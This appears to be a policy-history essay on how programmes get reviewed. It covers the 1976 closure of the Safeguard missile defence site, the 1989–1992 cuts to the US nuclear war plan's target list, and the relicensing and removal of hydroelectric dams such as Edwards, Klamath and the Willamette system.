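In February 1972, the Department of Defense counted 288 launchers for the SS-9, a large Soviet missile. The Soviets had tested a version with three warheads. If every SS-9 had carried three, the total would have been 864, and a perfect defence would have stopped 100 and missed 764. This is only an illustration, because American analysts thought the Soviets might have dropped the three-warhead version in favour of a newer missile, and an attacker would have spread its warheads over several missile fields.

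The calculation omits one advantage for the defenders, who could ignore warheads heading for empty ground and save their interceptors for those aimed at silos. The attacker, however, could draw off Spartans with decoys or target the single Missile Site Radar. At the end of 1969, officials had estimated that with a four-site system of 384 interceptors, 200 to 300 Minuteman missiles would survive the arrival of 1,000 to 1,400 Soviet warheads, but that 2,000 warheads would overwhelm the system. The treaty left the Army with about a quarter of those interceptors and no legal way to add more.

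### Ten months of operation

Before the site was complete, the Army was already planning to cut it back. In the summer of 1973 Defence Secretary James Schlesinger told the Army to plan for reduced operation in the 1977 fiscal year. In February 1974 he told Congress that Safeguard would operate at full capacity for only a year, to give the Army experience of running a missile defence. This was a much smaller purpose than saving the Minuteman force.

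Sources disagree about what was to happen afterwards. Schwartz (1997), in *Missile Defense*, writes that Army officials had already decided to shut the site down on 1 July 1976. Lang, the historian of the Army's missile defence command, writes that the Army was still looking for ways to keep it running at a lower level. The U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1976* (1977) also refers to a recommendation to reduce operations. It is therefore less certain that the Army had a firm plan to close the site completely than that it planned to stop full operation.

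Safeguard had a defensive role for just over ten months, from 1 April 1975, when it had 28 Sprints and 8 Spartans and its role was limited, until 10 February 1976. *MSR Deactivation*, a web page about the shutdown, includes a historic site's correction of the common story that Safeguard ran for just one day. In that story, the House of Representatives voted on 2 October 1975 to close it, the day after it became fully operational. Lang dates full operation to 28 September, while the Army's annual summary gives the planned date of 1 October.

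The House Appropriations Committee had recommended closure on 28 September. Its members cited the new Soviet missiles, the weakness of a single site and the small benefit of running it for only one more year. On 18 November Senator Edward Kennedy introduced an amendment that restricted the site's money to "expeditious termination and deactivation", and the Senate voted for closure. The House approved the final defence bill on 12 December by 314 votes to 57, according to Voteview's *94th Congress > House > Vote 576* (1975).

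President Gerald Ford signed the bill on 9 February 1976, although his administration had wanted to keep the site. In his signing statement, *Department of Defense Appropriation Act, 1976* (White House, 1976), he objected to provisions on Angola and artillery shells but did not mention Safeguard. At 2:58 the next afternoon, operators switched off the computers that ran the Missile Site Radar. One operator, Noel Laxdal, remembered the silence and wondering whether someone would change their mind and let them turn everything back on.

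Kennedy's amendment spared the Perimeter Acquisition Radar, which could warn of an attack even without interceptors and had detected a satellite in 1973. Engineers adapted it to assess attacks and track objects in space, and the Air Force took it over in October 1977. It is still in service, and in March 2026 it was on a list of early-warning radars due for major upgrades. Keeping the radar let Congress end the missile defence without discarding equipment that had another use.

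### Whether the reviews came too late

Schwartz puts the cost of Safeguard at nearly $6 billion, or $21.5 billion in 1996 prices. In March 1969 the Army had expected to build two sites for $4.4 billion. Inflation explains some of the increase, but the Army also finished only one of the two sites.

The closure also hurt people near the site. The Historic American Engineering Record's *Phase-Out / Abandonment of the SRMSC* quotes a 1975 estimate that 1,500 people in Langdon, about a third of the town's population, had jobs connected with Safeguard. School enrolment in the area fell by about half after the closure. One town had put in a new water system during the boom and could not afford to hire anyone to read the meters.

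Cancelling Safeguard earlier, at the end of June 1971, might have saved roughly $2.4 billion, minus the cost of breaking contracts. By then the Army had spent $2.3 billion and committed another $1 billion, out of a total since 1969 that *MSR Deactivation* gives as $5.7 billion.

It might also have lost Nixon the treaty. Kissinger believed missile defence was the American weapon the Soviets most wanted to stop, and Nixon told Jerome Wiesner, a former White House science adviser, that he needed it as a "bargaining chip". Spinardi doubts this was Nixon's only aim, since Nixon kept pushing to defend the population, which made Safeguard harder to get through Congress. But even a system that would not protect many missiles could help in negotiations, as long as the Soviets feared it would grow.

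Most of that value was gone once Nixon and Brezhnev had signed the treaty. The treaty also ruled out the chain of sites on which Kissinger had based his case for Safeguard in 1970. The summer of 1972 was therefore the best time to ask whether one site was worth finishing. Construction in North Dakota was about 80% complete in February, but the Army still had to pay for missiles, testing and crews. Officials could have argued for keeping the site as a hedge in case the treaty failed, or as leverage for the 1974 protocol. Schlesinger's plan to run it fully for only one year fits poorly with keeping it as a hedge.

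The annual reviews Nixon had promised failed as a check on Safeguard's purpose, because his own officials carried them out and construction continued unless he decided otherwise. Congress's control of funds worked better, because Safeguard needed new money every year. Congress used this control to hold back the additional sites and then to close the last one. Burr calls this the first time Congress had independently ended a nuclear weapons programme. "Independently" is a little strong, because the Defense Department had already planned to wind down full operation.

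Safeguard also had unusually weak support by 1975. Bell Laboratories wanted to leave the missile defence business, and the Army's own specialists preferred a newer design with smaller radars. Spinardi takes the closure as evidence that big weapons programmes do not always become impossible to stop, and notes that no long-term contract or international agreement prevented it. Congress would have found it much harder to close a system that its contractor and the armed forces were determined to keep.

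## Cutting the target list in the US nuclear war plan, 1989–1992

Congress could close Safeguard because its members knew what the system was meant to do and had to fund it every year. They had no such control over the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the secret US plan for using long-range nuclear weapons in a war. Between 1989 and 1992, officials under Defense Secretary Dick Cheney examined the plan and concluded that about half the warheads could meet its aims. They cut the target list sharply without changing those aims.

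### From presidential guidance to a list of targets

Military planners drew up the first SIOP, the US nuclear war plan, in 1960. According to *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004), a full strike would have sent more than 3,200 nuclear weapons against 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries. President Eisenhower said that the plan frightened the devil out of him. The head of the Marine Corps objected that it did not distinguish between communist countries at war with the United States and those that were not.

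Thirty years later, officials still made the plan in the same four steps, which Congress's audit office describes in GAO's *Strategic Weapons* (1991):

1. The president set broad aims in a directive.
2. The secretary of defense turned these into planning assumptions, types of attack and objectives, in a document of about 15 pages.
3. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officer, expanded that into about 250 pages of instructions, including how much damage to inflict.
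4. The Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff, at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command in Omaha, Nebraska, chose the targets and assigned weapons to them.

The Omaha staff began with an intelligence inventory of foreign installations and picked those that fitted the instructions. The targets fell into four groups: nuclear forces, political and military leaders, other military forces, and industries that would support a war. A computer model then placed aimpoints, some of which covered several installations. Each plan took about 18 months to prepare, and a new one took effect every 1 October.

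This yearly renewal did not include a review of the plan's purpose. New presidents usually reviewed targeting policy, but George H. W. Bush reaffirmed Ronald Reagan's 1981 guidance shortly after taking office in January 1989, before the Berlin Wall fell that November.

The process was also partly circular, because more weapons let the staff cover more targets, and the longer list then helped to justify more weapons. GAO said the staff's main task was to make the best use of existing weapons, and that deciding how many the country needed was a separate matter. Yet Strategic Air Command used the current target list as a starting point when it forecast its future needs.

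### Why one target took several warheads

Planners estimated the chance that a weapon would arrive and explode, then multiplied it by the chance that the explosion would do the required damage. If the result was too low, they could assign more weapons to the same aimpoint. If each weapon has a probability *p* of success, independent of the others, the probability that at least one of *n* weapons succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

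Kaplan's *The Illogic of Nuclear Escalation* reports that General Robert Kehler, who commanded US nuclear forces under President Obama, told civilian officials that one warhead was enough if they would accept 75% certainty of destroying a target, but that they needed two for 90%. The table extends his example to 100 targets, with *p*, the probability that one warhead destroys its target, set at 0.75.

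| Warheads per target | Chance of the required damage | Warheads used | Targets expected to suffer that damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 100 | 75 |
| 2 | About 94% | 200 | 94 |
| 3 | About 98% | 300 | 98 |

Raising the requirement from 90% to 95% therefore adds 100 warheads but destroys fewer than five more targets on average. Even those few may have been damaged without the extra warheads, because the planners counted a target that suffered slightly less than the specified damage as a failure, just like one that no warhead reached.

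So the choice of percentage could determine the size of the arsenal. In the 1960 plan, the Omaha staff required 97% certainty for seven targets, 95% for 213, 90% for 592 and 80% for 715. In early versions of the plan, the planners based their damage estimates on blast and left out fire (National Security Archive, 2018). Under the 1960 rules, destroying a city like Nagasaki would have taken three 80-kiloton weapons, while the bomb that struck Nagasaki had a yield of about 22 kilotons.

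### Who asked for the review

In Kaplan's account, the review began with a briefing for Cheney in 1989. Cheney brought Franklin Miller, a civilian who advised him on strategic weapons. Miller noticed that the briefing did not mention the limited attacks that official policy had promised presidents for years. Both men noticed that the plan aimed 725 nuclear weapons at the Soviet transport network. Cheney asked why, and the general giving the briefing promised to find out but never did. Cheney then sent Miller to Omaha and told the officers there to let him see everything.

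In *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc* (Los Angeles Times, April 1991), a former senior military official said that military leaders had asked for the review because the nuclear forces had "taken on a life of their own". General Lee Butler had pushed for reform as head of the Joint Chiefs' planning directorate. According to GAO, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs started the review in November 1989. That seems the safest account, since Miller needed Cheney's authority to get access and the chiefs' support to change anything.

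A book review published by the Arms Control Association places the first effective effort to cut back the plan earlier, during the Reagan administration. No rule required any of these officials to act, and the newspaper's military sources stressed how much depended on Cheney's willingness to spend time on the subject.

### What Miller's team found

Civilians in the Pentagon had previously overseen the plan mainly by checking a summary of it against the guidance. Miller's team could compare individual weapons with individual targets. Kaplan calls this the first time any official from Washington had truly scrutinised the plan. His 2016 essay *Rethinking Nuclear Policy* more cautiously describes it as the first time civilians had taken control of the plan since Robert McNamara revised it in 1961.

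The team found that planners had aimed 69 warheads at the missile defence system outside Moscow, which the Soviets had kept under the 1972 treaty. The system had 68 interceptors, and Strategic Air Command assigned one more warhead than that because it assumed that each interceptor would probably destroy one. American inspectors learned after the Cold War that the system was useless.

The plan targeted the Soviet tank army's tanks, the factory that made them, the steel mill that supplied the factory, the plant that processed the ore and the mine that produced it. Some analysts at Strategic Air Command had already pointed out that destroying a few central links would cripple such a chain, but their superiors had not acted on this. The planners had divided the work into compartments, so a target could look reasonable within its own compartment even if striking another target would make it irrelevant.

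One of Miller's assistants then asked an Omaha planner whether the cuts under negotiation with Moscow would stop Strategic Air Command from doing its job. The planner said that he did not do that kind of analysis. His staff aimed the available weapons at the targets on the list. They were not allowed to determine how many weapons the country needed, or whether a given attack would achieve its military aim.

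His answer showed Miller's team that the supply of weapons was driving the plan. In 1991, GAO described the same division of labour as a normal part of the process. Each office did its assigned job, but nobody in Omaha was responsible for asking whether the whole attack made sense.

### Butler takes command

General Lee Butler took over Strategic Air Command in January 1991. In a 1999 speech, *General Lee Butler Addresses the Canadian Network Against Nuclear Weapons*, he recalled that he then had full access to the war plan for the first time in 30 years. It listed 12,500 targets, to be attacked with some 10,000 weapons. He told his staff, who were aghast, that he would examine every target himself. He reasoned that if there had been only one target, he would have had to know everything about it, and that a long list did not make him any less responsible.

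Butler says in *General Lee Butler Reflects on Working Toward Peace* that the job took three years, but that within three months he was convinced the plan was grotesque. He was campaigning against nuclear weapons by the time he gave these accounts, which may have coloured his language. There is independent evidence that he examined the plan, because he told Congress in early 1991 that he would review every target and every weapon proposed for it.

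Butler also withdrew his support for $40 billion of new nuclear weapons programmes. He recommended taking the bombers off alert, and Bush approved this in September 1991. Butler then recommended abolishing Strategic Air Command. It closed in June 1992, and the new Strategic Command took over its planning.

### Reconciling the numbers

The plan is still secret, so the public figures come from officials' recollections, unnamed sources and partly declassified studies. Kristensen (2001), in *The Matrix of Deterrence*, drew on studies he obtained from Strategic Command under the Freedom of Information Act.

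| Date | Targets in the plan | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1980s | About 16,000 | Kristensen |
| January 1991 | 12,500 | Butler |
| Before the cuts reported in April 1991 | About 8,500 | Los Angeles Times |
| 1991, after several years of review | About 7,000 | Kristensen |
| About 2000 | 2,500–3,000 | Kristensen |

The figures of 12,500 and 8,500 are too far apart to be counts of the same thing. One source may have counted installations and the other aimpoints or a narrower list, but neither explains its method.

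The size of Cheney's cut is easier to establish. *The Phoenix Study*, a web page about a 1991 Strategic Air Command study, puts it at 2,500 targets, or 29% of 8,500. That percentage falls between two newspaper figures. In April 1991 the newspaper reported a reduction of about 20% or more, and in January 1992 the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Reviews Its Strategic Nuclear Deterrence Plans* put it at more than a third since the fall of the Berlin Wall.

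But it would explain only a little over a quarter of the fall from 16,000 to 7,000. If Kristensen's figures are right, officials removed most of those targets before Cheney's cut. However, the Los Angeles Times reported that planners had reduced the list only twice in 45 years, and never so deeply, so the total for the mid-1980s is much less certain than the size of the later cut. Butler claimed to have cut the targets by 75%. This probably covers his whole time in command, because it would have left about 3,100 targets, close to the later estimates.

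By the newspaper's figures, political change in Eastern Europe explains between 34% and 40% of the cut of 2,500 targets. In April 1991 it counted about 1,000 deleted targets there, including steel mills in Bulgaria and tank factories in Czechoslovakia. In January 1992 it attributed the loss of about 10% of targets, which would be 850 out of 8,500, to the Soviet army's withdrawal and the collapse of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance in Eastern Europe.

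Officials cut the other 1,500 or so targets because they interpreted the president's existing guidance more realistically and took account of effects beyond blast, such as fallout. Neither change depended on the end of the Cold War, so someone with enough authority could have removed much of the excess years earlier by comparing the plan with the guidance.

Sources agree better on the number of warheads the reviewers thought necessary, 5,888. Kaplan gives the starting figure as roughly 12,000, while his 2016 essay, citing Butler's memoir, gives 10,000. GAO's figure of 13,326 was the number the missiles and bombers could carry. Miller's civilians thought even 5,888 too many but accepted it as a compromise. According to Woolf's *A New Touchstone for Discussing U.S. Nuclear Policy* (2023), their figure guided US negotiators in the talks that produced the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty.

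### The question left out

Miller's team asked how many weapons the existing aims required, not whether the United States should keep those aims. Butler likewise promised Congress that he would judge targets by the president's directives. The review therefore brought the plan into line with its stated purpose, but it was not a full review of that purpose.

By January 1992, other people were asking the wider question of whom the United States now needed to deter. The Los Angeles Times reported that experts were surprised that Bush had not ordered a government-wide study of it. Proposals for the size of the arsenal depended on what people thought nuclear weapons should deter. A panel working for Strategic Air Command wanted to keep deterring attacks on Europe as well as on the United States, and proposed between 4,000 and 6,000 long-range weapons. A National Academy of Sciences study proposed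 an eventual 1,000 to 2,000, on the view that nuclear weapons should deter only nuclear attack. McNamara, who shared that view, wanted 1,000 or fewer.

Cheney's officials had good reasons to keep the review narrow. The Soviet Union existed until the end of 1991 and was still modernising its missiles. The officials also needed the Joint Chiefs' consent, which they could win by showing that fewer weapons would do the same job. Miller later argued that changing the strategy to justify deeper cuts would destroy the trust between civilian and military planners. This is a fair warning against starting from a desired number, but a weaker reason not to ask whether the strategy still suited the world, since an honest answer might have called for more weapons or fewer.

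The old aims shaped the next round of planning. Strategic Air Command's Phoenix study of September 1991 advised, "Handle the Soviet Union and you can deter all other potential threats." In 1992 the new Strategic Command chose a preferred force. In 1993, according to Kristensen, it compared nine options and penalized the alternatives for any capability they lost relative to that force. This scoring favored the preferred force, which came out best and became the basis of the government's 1994 review of nuclear policy.

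### What Congress's auditors could not see

Senator John McCain and Representative John Kasich had asked GAO to describe how officials chose targets. The Defense Department gave the auditors briefings and interviews but withheld the policy documents and the details of the war plan. The auditors wrote that this limited their ability to confirm officials' account of the process. Officials also told them that a major review had ended in May 1991 and had brought significant changes, but gave no details, so Congress did not learn from the audit what had been wrong with the plan.

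Secrecy had hampered people inside the government as well. The architects of the first SIOP restricted access to it by creating a special category, Extremely Sensitive Information. In *An Elusive Consensus* (1999), the political scientist Janne Nolan writes that very few people dealt with the guidance given to nuclear planners. Secrecy and technical complexity kept most elected officials out of the process, and the basic reasons for the plans were not widely debated.

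Much of this secrecy had a military purpose, because an enemy who knew the targets and timing could prepare for an attack. That does not explain why a career bomber officer had to wait 30 years to read the whole plan, or why cleared auditors could not compare it with the president's guidance. The system depended on insiders to find its mistakes, but they had divided the work so that hardly anyone saw all of it.

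### Targeting guidance since 1992

Reagan's 1981 guidance remained in force for almost six years after the Soviet Union collapsed. According to the Arms Control Association's *Reviewing Nuclear Guidance*, President Clinton replaced it in November 1997, reducing planned strikes on Russia and increasing those on China and "rogue" states. His directive reportedly also dropped the requirement to plan for winning a long nuclear war. China returned to the SIOP in 1998 after a 16-year absence.

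President George W. Bush issued new guidance in 2002. The Federation of American Scientists' *White House Guidance Led to New Nuclear Strike Plans Against Proliferators* describes how planners then added strikes on regional states to a national plan that had traditionally focused on Russia and China. Cuts to the list of Russian targets had left room in the plan for other purposes.

Congress ordered a second audit in 2011, which GAO published as *Strategic Weapons* (2012). The Defense Department again withheld the main guidance documents and the war plan. Officials told the auditors that the process for developing guidance was "virtually unchanged" since 1991, although the plan's structure and targets had changed a great deal. The chairman's instructions dated from 2004. His staff should have updated them after the defense secretary issued new guidance in 2008, but had delayed the update to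 wait for one policy review and then another.

Under President Obama, civilians again reviewed every weapon and target, this time with General Kehler. They met every couple of weeks for four months and concluded that the country could safely cut its deployed warheads by about a third, from the 1,550 allowed by a new treaty with Russia to about 1,000. Kaplan reports that Kehler and the Joint Chiefs would publicly support the cut only if Russia matched it. Obama agreed to this condition, and no cut followed.

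*Principals with Agency* (2022) uses Obama's nuclear reviews as evidence that better access to information does not by itself strengthen civilian control. Obama had advice from several sources but ended up with the policy the military favoured. According to the article, leaders often defer because opposing military advice is politically damaging. Obama also thought that cutting first would leave him less to bargain with. Either way, his officials had the access that Miller had needed Cheney's help to get, but it was not enough to produce a different policy.

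In 2023 Woolf wrote that US guidance still focused on threatening an adversary's military targets. Reviewing a book by current and former insiders, she noted that they credited the successful reviews to small groups of people who knew and trusted one another, and that experts with less conventional views had been received less warmly. President Biden approved new guidance in 2024, but it is classified, and the Pentagon has published only a summary.

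## Dams with a licence that expires and dams without one

Cheney's review of the war plan took place because a few officials chose to start it. Licences for private hydroelectric dams in the United States expire, as those for nuclear reactors do, so the dams' owners know decades ahead when they will face a review. Federally owned dams have no licence and no such date. Both groups of dams use the same technology and block the same kinds of migrating fish, and some dams in each cost more to run within the law than their power is worth. Comparing the two groups is a reasonable way to test what an expiry date adds, though they also differ in who bears the loss when a dam loses money.

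### Fifty years, then a new decision

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission licenses hydroelectric dams that belong to companies, towns and other non-federal owners. Congress set up the system in 1920, under an earlier commission, and capped original licences at 50 years so that owners would be secure during the term and the government could review each dam's purpose at the end of it. According to a 1968 Senate report, quoted in the Commission's policy statement of December 1994 (Federal Register, 1995), Congress wanted a chance to re-evaluate the use of each site "in light of changing conditions and national goals".

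An owner who wants a new licence must notify the Commission at least five years before the old one expires. The owner then consults wildlife agencies, tribes and local people, pays for studies of the river, and applies at least two years before the old licence expires. The Commission's staff assess the environmental effects, and the commissioners decide whether to issue a new licence and on what terms. A new licence normally lasts 30 to 50 years.

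Other government bodies can set terms that the Commission has to include in a licence. The Secretaries of the Interior and Commerce can require fishways, such as ladders or lifts that carry fish past a dam. Many dams were built without fishways, so their owners often first have to pay for one when they renew the licence. The department in charge of a national forest or other federal reservation can set conditions for a dam built there. A state can block the licence by refusing to certify that the project will meet water-quality standards.

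The scope of the review has grown since 1920. Under the original law, a project had to suit a broad plan for navigation, water power and "other beneficial uses", and the environment drew almost no comment in the final debates. In 1986 Congress told the Commission to give "equal consideration" to saving energy, protecting fish and wildlife, recreation, and other aspects of environmental quality. The commissioners must consider each of these properly, but they can still give more weight to power.

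A dam can keep operating after its licence expires. If the Commission has not decided by then, it issues a temporary annual licence, and another each year until it decides. Legislators added this provision in 1920 because they worried that closing a dam might leave a whole town without power. Electricity could then travel no more than 200 to 300 miles, so some towns depended on a single dam. The national grid has since removed that danger for most places, but the annual licences remain. Tacoma, Washington, ran its Cushman dams on them from 1974 until 1998. The old terms generally stay in force under an annual licence, so an owner who expects expensive new terms can gain from delay.

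### The power to refuse

Under the 1920 law, when a dam's licence ended, the government could take over the dam or the Commission could license it again, to the same owner or to someone else. In 1968 Congress added a licence for keeping a dam without using it for power. By the end of 1994 the government had never taken over a dam under this law, and the Commission had never issued a non-power licence. In nearly every case, the existing owner had applied for a new power licence and received it.

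The law did not expressly allow the Commission to refuse every applicant a licence and close a dam. In the 1994 statement, the commissioners concluded that they could do so if no conditions would bring the project up to the legal standard. They also claimed the power to order an owner to remove a dam. They expected to use both powers rarely, and wrote that refusals "would rarely occur" at existing projects. They thought it more likely that the Commission would offer a licence with costly conditions and the owner would turn it down.

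Dam owners objected that this would deprive them of compensation. If the government takes over a dam, it must pay the owner's net investment, up to the fair value of the property, plus certain damages. Owners argued that Congress had specified everything that could happen at the end of a licence, and had not included closure without payment. Commissioner Vicky Bailey agreed with them and dissented. She noted that in 1953 Congress had exempted city-owned dams from takeover so that cities could repay loans from power sales long after their first licences ended. A city that might have to close its dam and pay for its removal would find it even harder to borrow.

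The majority replied that Congress had designed takeovers so that the government could run a dam and have its electricity, not to make taxpayers buy out every project that did too much harm. It also argued that if the Commission had to license a dam that failed the legal standard, the Commission would have to ignore the standard.

Bailey was probably right about what legislators had in mind in 1920, when they wanted more dams and hardly discussed closing any. But the majority had the better reading of the law as it stood in 1994, because Congress had by then provided for dams to stop making power and had told the Commission to consider much more than electricity. In 2006 a federal appeals court sided with the Commission in the dispute over Tacoma's Cushman dams. It concluded that Congress had implicitly given the Commission power to shut projects down, either by refusing a licence or by setting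 reasonable conditions that an owner would not accept. That case was about conditions, so the court did not rule on an actual refusal.

### When it pays an owner to leave

Decommissioning, or retiring a project, can mean anything from switching off the turbines to removing the dam and restoring the river. Removing a dam can do damage by releasing decades of built-up silt downstream, sometimes with toxic chemicals in it. People may also have built houses around the reservoir, or a town may get its drinking water from it. For these reasons the Commission has commonly left dams in place after their owners gave up their licences.

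The cost of decommissioning a dam affects whether its owner will accept a new licence. Let *V* be the value of the power over the new term after ordinary running costs, *C* the cost of meeting the licence's new conditions, and *D* the cost of decommissioning. An owner who accepts the licence ends up with *V* − *C*, and an owner who decommissions the dam pays *D*. Decommissioning is cheaper only if *C* is greater than *V* + *D*.

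Suppose the power is worth $6 million and the licence conditions cost $10 million, so the owner would lose $4 million by accepting the licence. The owner should close the dam if closure costs $3 million, but keep running it at a loss if closure costs $5 million. High closing costs can therefore keep a dam in service even when its power is worth less than the cost of meeting the conditions. The commissioners noted this in 1994, and added that it gave people who wanted a dam closed a reason to help pay for the closure.

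In January 1994, federal estimates for removing two dams on the Elwha River in Washington State and restoring the river ran up to $300 million, about a quarter of it for the removal itself. The Commission still declined to make every dam owner save for closure in advance, as owners of nuclear plants must. It said it would consider requiring a fund where a dam seemed likely to close within 30 years or its owner looked financially weak. It also promised to look closely at sales of failing dams, because an owner might sell one to a buyer who couldn't afford to close it.

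### Edwards Dam

The Commission used its claimed power three years later, on Edwards Dam, which had crossed the Kennebec River at Augusta, Maine, since 1837. Its 3.5-megawatt plant supplied about 0.1% of Maine's electricity. The dam stopped salmon, shad, sturgeon and other fish from swimming upriver from the sea. Its licence expired in 1993, and the owner, the Edwards Manufacturing Company, kept operating the dam under annual licences while seeking a new one.

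A coalition of conservation groups argued for removing the dam. Fishways would have cost about $10 million, which the Commission's staff judged considerably more than the cost of removal. They would also have done little for sturgeon, striped bass and smelt, which seldom use them. Removal was therefore better for the fish as well, and other plants could easily replace the small amount of power lost.

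On 25 November 1997 the Commission refused the new licence and ordered the company to remove the dam at its own expense. The Commission had never before ordered a dam removed against its owner's wishes. The company contested the order, and a court might well have had to decide whether the 1994 policy was lawful.

A settlement in May 1998 made that unnecessary. The company agreed to give the dam to the state of Maine and did not have to pay for its removal. The owners of dams further upstream and Bath Iron Works, a shipbuilder near the river's mouth, provided about $7.25 million to remove the dam and restore fish to the river. The dam owners contributed in return for more time to install their own fish passage, and the shipbuilder paid to make up for habitat it would damage by expanding its yard. Contractors breached the dam on 1 July 1999 and reopened about 17 miles of river.

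The settlement cut the company's *D* in the inequality above to almost nothing. The Commission's order made the settlement possible, because without it the company had little reason to hand over a working dam. Because the order was never carried out as written, the Edwards case is stronger evidence that a credible threat to refuse a licence can start a negotiation than that the Commission can close a dam by itself.

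### The Klamath dams

A much larger removal followed the same pattern, except that no licence renewal was refused. PacifiCorp, an electricity company, owned four dams on the Klamath River in Oregon and California with a combined capacity of more than 160 megawatts. Their licence expired in 2006. Tribes along the river, including the Yurok and Karuk, had campaigned for removal to bring back the salmon they depended on. During the renewal process, federal agencies demanded fishways at the dams, and PacifiCorp came to see removal as cheaper and less risky for its customers, as long as somebody capped its share of the cost.

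The parties signed a settlement in 2010 that needed Congress's approval. When Congress had not approved it by the end of 2015, they rewrote it so that only the Commission needed to agree. The budget was about $450 million, of which PacifiCorp's customers paid $200 million through their bills and California provided up to $250 million from a bond. PacifiCorp was to transfer the dams to a new non-profit company that would demolish them. In 2020 the Commission required PacifiCorp to stay on the licence because it doubted that the new company could cope with cost overruns. Oregon and California then agreed to take PacifiCorp's place on the licence alongside the non-profit.

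The Commission approved the removal in November 2022, and crews finished taking out the dams in 2024. For most of the 16 years between expiry and approval, the dams generated power under annual licences. The expiry date gave the tribes and agencies a chance to intervene, but it did not force a quick decision.

### How often dams come out

Edwards and Klamath are famous partly because such cases are rare. *Removing Obstacles to Dam Removal* (Smith, Amos and colleagues, 2024), a University of Oregon report commissioned by a conservation fund, counts 39 dams removed while under the Commission's jurisdiction. The owners proposed removal in all but one case, presumably Edwards.

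An owner who proposes removing a dam may be under heavy pressure to do so, however. PacifiCorp proposed to remove its dams after federal agencies had demanded expensive fishways. Smith and colleagues found that project economics, including the cost of complying with regulations, was the most common reason for removal, and that settlements played a part in almost 70% of removals. The figure of one forced removal therefore understates the effect of regulation, but it is still fair evidence that the Commission hardly ever closes a dam that its owner is determined to keep.

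The authors also give figures for 2010 to 2022, some of them from the Department of Energy.

| Outcome, 2010–2022 | Number |
|---|---|
| Projects that received a new licence from the Commission | 121 |
| Orders ending a hydropower licence | 68 |
| Dams removed under the Commission's jurisdiction | 16 |
| Dams of all kinds removed in the United States | 1,067 |

These rows show that licences end much more often than dams come down. At most 16 of the 68 orders could have led to a removal within the period, and removals under the Commission made up 1.5% of the national total. The rows do not all describe the same group of dams, because an owner can give up a licence in the middle of its term and some of the projects may already have been idle.

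Part of the explanation is that the Commission's staff compare each option with the river as it is now, with the dam in place, and presume that retirement deserves study only in "rare instances". Smith and colleagues want them to compare the options with a river without the dam. The present method is partly reasonable, because people have adapted to the reservoir and removal would have real costs. But it also means that damage the dam did decades ago hardly counts against a new licence. Some small projects never go through relicensing, because the Commission has exempted them from licensing and their permission doesn't expire.

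An owner who gives up a licence can often leave the dam behind. General supervision then passes to the state, if the state has a programme for it. In 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the Commission's decision to let an owner surrender its licence and leave two dams standing on the Salmon Falls River, between Maine and New Hampshire. American Whitewater, a river conservation group, had challenged the decision because it wanted the dams removed. A review can therefore end a dam's official purpose without changing the structure or most of its effect on the river.

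Opposition to removal has also become more organised since the Klamath removals. Pacific Gas and Electric wants to give up two dams it owns in the Potter Valley project in northern California, but allies of President Trump are trying to save them. *Trump allies hit setback in fight to save California’s Potter Valley dams* (von Kaenel, 2026) reported an early defeat for their campaign in July 2026. Congress may also change the relicensing process. *US hydropower policy reforms target licensing and development* (International Water Power, 2026) described bills in November 2026 meant to address some of its difficulties. Faster decisions would shorten the time dams spend on annual licences, but limits on what agencies can demand would weaken the pressure that has produced most removals.

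### Federal dams and the power of 1970

The Commission does not license the dams of the Army Corps of Engineers, the military agency that builds and runs many of the country's flood defences and waterways. Congress authorises each dam for stated purposes, and the authorisation lasts until Congress changes it.

Section 216 of the Flood Control Act of 1970 gives the Corps a general power to review completed projects when it finds this advisable because of "significantly changed physical or economic conditions". It can then recommend changes to the structures or how it operates them. The Corps has used this power to study whether the government should dispose of projects it no longer needs, including disused navigation locks.

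On paper, section 216 is broad. It allows a review when conditions change, which is what should prompt a review of purpose, and an old dam does not have to wait 50 years for one. But the Corps decides for itself whether conditions have changed enough, and nothing happens to the dam if it never starts a review. It also needs money for the study and can only make recommendations to Congress.

### Thirteen dams and eight purposes

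The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers runs 13 dams in Oregon's Willamette Valley, most of them on rivers where Chinook salmon and steelhead used to breed upstream. Congress authorised the system in 1938 and in later acts, mainly to control floods. The Corps' *Willamette Valley System Operations and Maintenance Draft Supplemental Environmental Impact Statement* (2025) lists its other purposes as hydropower, fish and wildlife, recreation, navigation, irrigation, water supply and water quality. Eight of the dams generate power, which the federal Bonneville Power Administration sells. Congress also authorised power at Blue River Dam, but the Corps never installed generators there.

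Young salmon swimming to the sea struggle to find the outlets deep below the surface of a full reservoir, and many of those that go through the turbines die. The Corps can help them by drawing the water down close to the outlets in autumn, but this leaves less water for generating power. Adult salmon swimming upstream cannot get over such tall dams, so workers trap them and truck them past.

The Corps completed an environmental study of the whole system in 1980 and did not begin another until April 2019. Endangered species law led to the new study, rather than doubt about the value of the power. The Corps had to find a way of running the dams that would not threaten the survival of protected fish. It defined the study's purpose as operating the system for all eight authorised purposes while obeying that law, and screened out options that did not fit this definition. After six years it had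 seven alternatives to current practice, all of which kept hydropower.

### Three orders from Congress

Oregon's representatives used the water bills that Congress passes about every two years to raise a question the Corps had left out, whether the dams should keep generating power. In the 2020 act, Congress ordered a report on ending power generation as a purpose of the Cougar and Detroit dams. In the 2022 act, it asked for a report covering hydropower across the Willamette system. The Corps missed the deadlines, for which Congress had set no penalty, and by default the dams kept generating power in the meantime.

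The third order, in the Water Resources Development Act of 2024, was harder to ignore. President Biden signed the act on 4 January 2025, when the Corps was about to finish its study. Under section 1326, the Corps could not complete its review of the system until it had formally analysed an alternative that stopped hydropower, "notwithstanding hydropower being an authorized purpose". This time, delay would hurt the agency, because it needed a completed review to show that its operations were lawful.

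The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers published its final study in April 2025 without the option Congress had demanded, which was to stop hydropower. It adopted some short-term measures for fish in May and released a draft supplement in November. In the supplement, the Corps described stopping hydropower as "not aligned with the original purpose and need". It could have rewritten the statement of purpose but decided not to, to keep the process efficient. This left stopping hydropower as the only option in the study that did not meet the study's stated purpose.

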